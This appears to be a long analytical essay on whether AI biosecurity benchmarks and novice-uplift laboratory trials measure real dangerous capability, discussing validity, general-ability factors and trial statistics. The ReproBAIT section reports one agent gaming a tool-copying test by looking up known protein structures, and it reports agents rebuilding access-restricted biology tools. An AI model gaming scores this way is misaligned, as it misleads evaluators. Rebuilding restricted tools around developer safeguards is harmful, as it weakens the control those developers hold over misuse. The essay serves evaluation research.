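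Average scores are also a poor measure of how much a model helps with a project that needs every step to work. If a model gives perfect help with nine steps of a ten-step project and none with the tenth, it scores 90% and the project still fails. A model that helps only with the one step that has defeated every previous novice scores 10%, but it could be more dangerous. *LABBench2* gives a milder example. On its questions about DNA and protein sequences, models did well at judging the properties of a whole sequence and badly at finding or changing particular parts of it, and the paper warns that the combined score can hide such bottlenecks.

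Benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that they can write and mark in large numbers. *LABBench2* says it limits itself to abilities that are "easily measurable yet fundamental to the research process", and lists laboratory work, unclear goals and projects lasting weeks among the things it simplifies. A danger test has to start with a particular threat and the steps that make it difficult to carry out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends, for a similar reason, that researchers aim their experiments more precisely at biological risk. Danger tests take longer to build, and their builders may be unable to publish the questions.

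### Planted errors and real failures

ProtocolQA's questions are convenient because planting an error in a working protocol guarantees a known right answer. *LABBench2* reports that, for ProtocolQA2, experts had to choose errors that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature.

The original questions come from published protocols, so the correct version is often available online. A user who suspected a mistake could compare the two texts line by line without an AI model. More importantly, a novice working from the published protocol would never encounter the planted error. Novices are more likely to fail because they contaminated a sample, measured something badly or left out a step so obvious to experts that nobody wrote it down. In these cases the protocol is correct, so comparing it with another copy won't help. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench's questions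 more artificially constructed than VCT's, and thought VCT much more informative about biological risk, partly because it tests unwritten know-how relevant to creating animal pathogens.

The questions still measure something useful. A model that can explain why the wrong temperature ruins an experiment probably understands that part of the experiment, and may be able to help when someone gets the temperature wrong by accident. But a model may also answer correctly because it memorised the original protocol and noticed that one number had changed. The score alone doesn't show which happened. ProtocolQA2 partly addresses this problem by using longer protocols, including some unpublished ones supplied by experts.

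*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier OpenAI system card, asks whether the multiple-choice test ProtocolQA is clearly easier than helping a novice. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This matters because a low score is reassuring only if a model that failed the test would also fail at the dangerous task. The test is easier in some ways, since the question includes the full protocol and a clear description of what went wrong. But it may be harder in others, because the model gets one chance to find the error the question writer had in mind, whereas a novice could describe the problem, try a suggestion and come back with more details.

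The novice also has to do much of the work that ProtocolQA does for the model. They have to notice that an experiment has failed, work out which observations matter and describe them accurately. They then have to understand the model's advice and carry it out. Trials with human users test the person and the model together. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that in one such trial, a laboratory study from 2025, models had often given novices incorrect advice.

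### The same benchmark with a different model

Even if OpenAI validated its interpretation of ProtocolQA scores for one model, that interpretation might not hold for the next. In *Measuring the Ruler* (2026), Schmon argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only when someone has validated the benchmark together with the system taking it. The same benchmark can support different conclusions about two models because developers trained them differently.

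Two students get 90% on a vocabulary test of 100 words. One has read widely for years, and the other memorized the list last week. Only the first student's score is decent evidence of a large vocabulary. For AI models, the equivalent of memorizing the list could be training on the benchmark's questions, on the sources behind them or on thousands of exercises in the same format. Training a model to find planted errors in protocols, for example, would probably raise its ProtocolQA score. It might also make the model better at troubleshooting real experiments, but evidence about earlier models would not be enough to assume so.

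Schmon applies this to saturation, the point at which leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. Researchers usually respond by building a harder test, but Schmon thinks saturation is also evidence about whether the scores still mean what they used to. The paper's examples are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A near-perfect score on HumanEval could mean that a model has become an excellent programmer, or that years of training aimed at this kind of task have made the score a weaker indicator of general programming ability.

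Borsboom and colleagues, who treat validity as a property of the test, could accept most of this. They would ask whether troubleshooting skill still causes the differences in scores, and the answer could change when the models change. The more serious objection is that if every model needs its own validation, and companies release new models every few months, the evidence may always be out of date.

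Schmon proposes something less demanding, a short Validity Transfer Report in which a benchmark's publishers can set out the assumptions behind applying it to other systems. For ProtocolQA, these might include that the model has not memorised the original protocols and that its developer has not trained it on many similar questions. When a new model arrives, someone could check whether the assumptions still hold and redo only the validation that depends on any that don't.

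The people who write a benchmark usually don't know how future models will be trained, and the developers who do know rarely publish the details. For example, FutureHouse could describe in a report what would undermine ProtocolQA scores, but only OpenAI could say whether any of it had happened to Astra.

### A benchmark for scientists and a benchmark for security

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 show how much a benchmark's design depends on the question it was built to answer. OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says the benchmark is meant to help scientists speed up biological research and tests whether AI agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes.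 The model gets images of gels and bacterial colony plates, microscope pictures and instrument readings.

OpenAI explains that older benchmarks often use images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Images from ordinary work are an improvement on planted errors, since a smudged gel may have several plausible explanations and no published version to check it against. They also bring the benchmark closer to the skills that OpenAI thinks hold novices back, so a company might well want to use it one day to test for dangerous capabilities. The company would then have to show that routine tasks at an enzyme firm resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon. It would also have to consider whether a novice could produce a usable gel or photograph.

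Some developers of biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins, keep their code private to control who uses it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, and SecureBio built ReproBAIT to test whether a coding agent could get around this safeguard by rebuilding a tool from its published description (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, *ReproBAIT*, 2026). They gave four agents the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. In some attempts the agent saw only the abstract of the paper about the tool, and in others it saw the whole paper. These conditions match a choice real developers face about how much to publish.

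The scoring also depends on the question the test is meant to answer. An agent's score is its copy's performance as a percentage of the original tool's on the same measure, so 100% means that the copy performs as well as the original on that measure. The score can therefore be interpreted without testing other agents. In their text, Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best of three attempts, since someone trying to copy a tool would probably try several times and keep the best version. This choice can make a large difference. Given the full paper on RFdiffusion3, a program that generates protein structures, Claude Opus 5 scored 60.0%, 7.4% and 1.1% in three attempts, an average of 22.8%.

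The agents did well on two of the three tools. On a private tool for designing molecules, all four came close to or exceeded the original, at an average cost of about $13 an attempt. On ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 reached 112.5% on its best attempt. Seeing the full paper raised the agents' average on ProteinMPNN only from 84.5% to 92.2%, so a developer who published just the abstract would have gained little protection.

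On RFdiffusion3, the hardest of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% but failed because it had looked up known structures in a table it made instead of training a program to generate new ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues noticed because 86% to 98% of its structures were nearly identical to entries in a public database. This is the problem Schmon describes. The measure works for the original tool, which does generate structures, but a high score means something else for an agent that has found a shortcut. Claude Opus 5's 60% was also doubtful, because its structures almost entirely lacked β-sheets, a common component of natural proteins, and their absence may have made a high score easier to get. The researchers did not count any attempt on this tool as a clear success.

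Muthupandiyan and colleagues also looked for signs that agents were remembering the tools from training. An AI judge flagged 24 of the 72 attempts, seven of them as clear cases, and 17 of the 24 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools. Memory matters less here than in a research benchmark, because a model that has memorised how to build a restricted tool is a problem for the tool's developer whether or not it understands what it is doing. But the researchers want to know about tools that no model has seen, and success from memory is poor evidence about those.

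ReproBAIT's scores are also limited evidence of real-world capability. It covers three tools, and only some of what each can do. The main score for the molecule designer is the share of its molecules that are chemically valid, which doesn't show that any of them would have a biological effect. Failures are also hard to interpret. RFdiffusion3's original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, so an agent with more time or better hardware might succeed. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so its ability is unknown.

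The abstract on the Institute's website says that tool developers "need to be increasingly cautious" about what they publish. In the full paper, Muthupandiyan and colleagues say only that developers may need to be. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, partly because the agents received their training data ready to use. Someone copying a restricted tool might have to find and assemble that data first, and the researchers suggest studying data controls further as a way to reduce misuse.

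## Whether benchmarks measure the capabilities they name

A model may score well on ProtocolQA because it is good at troubleshooting experiments. But it could also score well because it follows long instructions carefully, has learned how test writers think, or is good at almost everything. Researchers can look for these other explanations by comparing scores across benchmarks.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a method for checking whether a test measures the construct it names. Scores on two tests of the same construct should correlate, which is called convergent evidence. Scores on tests of different constructs should correlate less, which is called discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies both ideas to mathematics. A model that is above average on one maths benchmark should be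 above average on another. But if maths scores correlate just as closely with scores on history trivia, there is little reason to credit the model with a mathematical ability distinct from a general one.

Suppose a researcher tests several dozen models on biology and programming, using a multiple-choice test and a written test for each subject. The invented correlations below show three ways the results could come out.

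| Pair of tests | Subject matters most | One general ability | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different subject, different format | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If a model's scores depend mostly on subject, its score on one biology test predicts its score on the other well and its programming scores poorly, which is what the researcher hopes to see. If they depend mostly on one general ability, the two biology tests agree just as well, but the programming tests predict the biology scores as well as the biology tests predict each other. A researcher who checked only whether the biology tests agree would miss this. If scores depend mostly on format, the multiple-choice tests predict one another whatever their subject, and "biology" is the wrong name for what the multiple-choice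 biology test measures.

### What benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, found that only 35.2% of the papers compared their new benchmark with others for similar abilities. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers accepted even weak evidence, such as a builder's suggestion that the design captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

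Many benchmark builders had not settled what they were measuring. Of the papers that defined the ability they tested, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for any skill a question requires besides the one it is meant to measure. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of them. A developer could apply this to ProtocolQA by asking models plain factual questions about the same protocols. If a model got those wrong too, its low score might reflect poor reading rather than a weak grasp of biology.

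The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and many tests for dangerous capabilities come from companies.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general capability. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks to one number per model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then compared each model's rank on this number with its rank on each safety benchmark.

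About half of the safety benchmarks largely followed general capability. The correlation with general capability was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.78 for GPQA, which its builders meant for research on supervising AI. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

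For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the correlations with capability were −0.88 in biology, −0.81 in chemistry and −0.86 in cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and more capable models knew more of the hazardous material. They conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since a more capable model scores worse on it.

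That is right, but a strong correlation of either sign is a problem for anyone using WMDP to detect biological danger. Squaring the correlation shows that general capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in models' ranks on the biology questions. The remaining 23% or so includes both random error and anything specific to biology.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. It gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, taken from the benchmark's own paper or an existing classification. Hardly any benchmark has been properly validated, so there was no trusted standard to compare the others with. The paper therefore checked whether benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other more than with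 the rest.

The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best models barely beat the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on how models formatted their answers. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Desai and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ordered the models.

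On 37 benchmarks they could also analyse individual answers, using an item response model. Testing specialists use such models to separate how able a test taker is from how hard a question is. The version here has one parameter per question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. The formula assumes that every question on a benchmark tests the same ability and is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones.

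Desai and colleagues fitted this formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers and used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted them. AUC is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely raise the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

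Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave different results. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs that measured bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe text had correlations that were close to zero or negative. Modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 for these safety pairs, compared with 0.012 for capability pairs. So a developer's good results on one bias benchmark might not hold on another.

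Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not be correlated. "Bias" may likewise cover several things, and a model could do well on some and badly on others.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because with summarisation excluded, those with different labels agreed as closely as those with the same label. The difference between the two averages rounded to 0.00. Giving each model separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark raised the AUC by 0.011, while doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks raised it by 0.016. The data therefore gave no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

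The method can detect real differences in what benchmarks measure. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones that sound alarming. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.42, and modelling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062.

Answer format mattered too. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, sharing a label no longer helped predict agreement. However, most of the benchmarks graded by a language model test refusal or over-refusal, so it's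 hard to say how much of this effect is due to the grading.

The bias benchmarks are a clearer example. The average correlation between racial bias and gender bias scores on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between gender bias scores on two different benchmarks.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, appears to measure reasoning. Its questions are about short descriptions of social situations, and some can't be answered from the description. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern for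 the BBQ questions that do have an answer, with a correlation of 0.77 between accuracy and general capability. Even so, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from these benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

WMDP was one of the 56, but Desai and colleagues labelled it "unsafe behavior", along with a test of whether models flatter users and a questionnaire about risky AI tendencies. Knowing about pathogens has little in common with flattery, so results for the whole label are weak evidence about hazardous knowledge. The scoring also mixed knowledge with willingness to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers marked every refusal as wrong. OpenAI avoids this error by also calculating a score that counts refusals as successes.

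### One capability or many

Desai and colleagues say that general ability may drive scores on many of the benchmarks, but they did not remove its effect before comparing labels. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed general intelligence as the explanation. Researchers look for such a general ability with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few underlying quantities called factors.

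The leading factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and usually more in AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026) warns in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* against treating such a factor as a cause. It may only summarise that later models are better at everything, partly because developers train them on similar text and aim at the same benchmarks.

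Two researchers have tried to remove this kind of trend. Kearns looked at model size, using openly available models' results on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

Kearns also built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects several abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, flattening near the top and bottom of the scale. The dominant factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But almost the same three factors appeared when Kearns kept the curve and left size out, so the single factor may have resulted more from the flattening of scores than from model size.

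Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. On a public leaderboard in July 2026, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that 12 benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Removing the date trend reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but with only 96 model configurations, the margin of error on that drop was wide enough to include no change.

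Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks based on paid work or multi-step tool use measured something the other benchmarks didn't. By the rules Zhu had fixed in advance, they didn't form a separate factor. But when Zhu hid one of the four and predicted it from the other benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. With some prediction methods the simple average did better, and where three factors did better, their advantage was at least as large for benchmarks unrelated to paid work. The scores seem to reflect more than one ability, but the extra abilities show up only weakly and don't match the benchmarks' names.

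The general factor could also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A comparable calculation on Zhu's newer and larger sample gave 79%.

### If a biology score is mostly a general score

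Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than the last one on a virology benchmark. If the score mostly reflects general capability, the rise is poor evidence that the model has become unusually good at virology. It shows that the new model is better overall, which the developer already knew from maths and programming scores.

Several biology results together would also be weaker evidence than they appear if they all track general capability. OpenAI, for example, used four to judge GPT-6 Astra, and under that condition they would be closer to one measurement repeated four times than to four separate findings.

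There is little direct evidence on whether the biology benchmarks that developers use are like this. Kearns, Krakauer and Zhu all studied general benchmarks, not VCT or ProtocolQA. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that models with higher overall capability scores tended to do better on ProtocolQA and a similar test. But the capability score averages general benchmarks with the other parts of LAB-Bench, so the comparison can't show whether general ability or biological skill was responsible.

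Some developers already run routine tests alongside specialised ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes 200 questions on routine molecular biology as context for its more specialised tests. With scores on both from several dozen models, researchers could check whether the specialised tests measure anything the routine questions don't.

A strong general factor could also help testers. If one factor drives nearly all scores, it may drive a model's ability to help with weapons too, and then any benchmark hard enough to separate the leading models could serve as a warning. A high score wouldn't identify the specific danger, but it would be a good reason to run more tests. Ren and colleagues lean towards this view when they conclude from the WMDP results that models' potential for weaponisation rises with their general capability. A strong general factor would also support the old argument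 from low scores on biology quizzes, since the subject of the quiz would hardly matter.

Such an alarm would not distinguish biological risks from cyber risks, which call for different safeguards. Almost every new flagship model would set it off, because almost all are more capable than their predecessors. It could also miss a small model trained intensively on virology, since the correlations come mostly from general-purpose models. The evidence that dangerous help rises with general capability is also limited, because WMDP shows only that more capable models answer more questions about hazardous subjects, not that they are more useful to an attacker.

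### Evidence that would separate the two readings

To find out whether a biology benchmark measures biology, researchers need to compare models that differ in biological skill but have similar general capability. They could use models from the same period with similar general scores but different amounts of biology in their training. The model trained on more biology should do better on several biology benchmarks and no better on law or programming. If its biology scores were no higher, the benchmarks would be poor measures of biological skill, though they might still be useful as a general warning.

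Deliberately changing a model is a stronger test, because everything else about it stays nearly the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can help detect a meaningful change of this kind even if it measures a broad capability poorly. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one unlearning method lowered models' WMDP scores while leaving most of their general capability intact. WMDP scores must therefore depend partly on something that developers can remove separately, even though the scores closely follow general capability across ordinary models. This is the best evidence so far against treating WMDP as just another test of general capability.

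A lower score on WMDP doesn't show that a model has become safer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that the score is only a proxy, and that the hazardous capability may not be completely or robustly gone. A model might fail the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and still give useful answers when someone asks in another way.

An easier check is to test how well a crude shortcut scores. According to the same review, a program can solve some benchmarks on biological sequences using simple statistics, such as the length of a DNA sequence. If a program can score highly by counting letters, a high score is weak evidence of biological understanding, even if the benchmark correlates well with others.

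Zhu proposes two checks for anyone launching a benchmark. The first is to remove the trend with release date and see whether the benchmark still separates from the general factor. The second is to predict its scores from other benchmarks and see whether several factors do better than a single average. For biology, it would be best to hide all the biology benchmarks at once, since otherwise they would help predict one another. Zhu calls this the sharper test but did not do it for the work benchmarks.

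Even perfect results on all these checks would not show that a score predicts harm. A correlation across models compares one test with another, and tests can correlate because they omit the same thing. If VCT, ProtocolQA and WMDP ranked 50 models identically, and that ranking had little to do with maths or programming, researchers would have excellent evidence of a distinct ability to answer biology questions. But a novice using the best of those models might still fail in the laboratory. Zhu finds the same limit in work benchmarks, and says they need to be checked against independently assessed performance on realistic professional tasks. The closest equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial of uplift.

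## Whether scores predict what people can do with a model

In a laboratory trial of uplift, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, then compare what each group achieves. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more able or more determined than people who don't. The outcome is a physical sample that passes or fails inspection, which is as close as researchers can safely get to the outcome biology benchmarks are meant to predict.

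Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest one in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site gave them no protocols or technical instruction, and they had to work out which materials to ask for. The five tasks modelled parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it passed.

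The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Active Site chose these models for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a part of LAB-Bench on planning DNA assembly. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, one of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial therefore came close to directly testing how much a beginner gains from a high-scoring model.

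Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

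Active Site had registered the last row in advance as its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to models about three quarters of the time.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

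The trial found no evidence that models helped people finish the core tasks, but it doesn't show that they didn't help. Only nine people finished, so luck for one or two participants could have changed which group did better. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

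Active Site chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, a trial this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. Even if models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

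Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Under the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. But other results also suggest that models helped. When they split the tasks into 22 steps, they found that more people in the model group than in the other group reached each of 21 steps. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

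The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, which many people had expected. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. If 27% of the model group had finished, that would have been about 21 people, but only four did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they also expected models to help more than they did.

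### From a trial to an attack

Someone could complete every core task and still be unable to make a weapon or carry out an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Active Site had also simplified some of the tasks, particularly DNA assembly, and the virus was easier to make than influenza.

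In other ways the trial may have been harder than real life. Participants had 156 hours of sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might spend a year on the project or have accomplices. People may also get better at using models. Everyone had four hours of training in this before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR thinks trials could underestimate what models make possible for reasons like this. The trial's data only weakly support this idea, because neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. But how much people used the models was not randomized, and those who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

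The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because models will make experts dangerous first. METR agrees that trials with experts are needed, but expects them to be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and if the task is to develop something new, researchers have no established protocol to measure success against.

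To estimate how much a trial like this should change anyone's view of the danger, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the model group finished and only 5% of the internet group did. The forecasters therefore thought laboratory success was relevant to the risk but far from the only factor. These are opinions about a rare event, and the experts among the forecasters had just been badly wrong about the trial.

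### The same generation of models on benchmark questions

A study by Scale AI and SecureBio, also published in February 2026, seems to contradict Active Site's result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight benchmarks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

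Novices got about 5% of the answers right with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The paper's abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer rose from roughly 1:19 to roughly 1:5, while accuracy a little more than tripled. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objects that the multiplier stops sounding impressive once readers see how low both percentages are. That is a reasonable complaint about the headline, but 17% is better than it looks, because expert virologists average only 22.1% on VCT. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have held them back.

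Models working alone often scored higher on benchmark questions than novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues think the novices were not making full use of the models. Whatever the reason, a developer who reports only the model's own score may overstate what a novice would achieve with it on the same questions.

This study found a large effect and Active Site didn't, but both gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. Chance can't easily explain it either. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing Active Site's core tasks by 4.16, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, which is above the trial's confidence interval, whose upper end is about 17%.

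The more likely explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues had novices answer benchmark questions with a model's help, and kept the original questions and marking. Someone who knew the subject had already identified each problem, put it into technical language and, in most of the eight benchmarks, listed the possible answers. A novice could give the question to a model and submit its answer. In Active Site's laboratory, novices had no prepared questions, so they had to identify and describe the problems themselves and then carry out the answers.

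*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two studies that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the model's answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but all its participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly have detected such an effect.

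### Wrong advice before the laboratory work began

Some people took Active Site's result as confirmation that a lack of practical skill is what holds novices back. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reanalyzed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They published the reanalysis in November 2026.

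They looked closely at DNA assembly, the one task on which the model group did slightly worse. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This planning can be done on a computer, and models ought to be good at it. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so on those figures about four in five people with a sound plan failed in the laboratory.

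But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues say, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still didn't succeed, so practical skill was also a problem. These figures cover only the people who had models, so they can't show whether the internet group planned better or worse. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the requests turned out to be a poor guide to what people used.

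Active Site chose the models partly for their scores on a benchmark about planning DNA assembly, yet they often gave novices wrong advice on that same task. The scores had therefore failed to carry over to the novices' problem before any lab work began. One reason may be that the novices asked less precise questions than the experts who write benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models were much less reliable than 2026 models when a prompt was poor. A benchmark builder could test for this by asking each question once in an expert's words and once in a confused beginner's, using the many examples in Active Site's transcripts as a guide.

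### How much protection inexperience gives

The reanalysis bears on an older argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. If novices fail mainly because they lack this knowledge, a model could answer every question about virology and still not help them much. A high score is more worrying if they can pick it up quickly or do without it.

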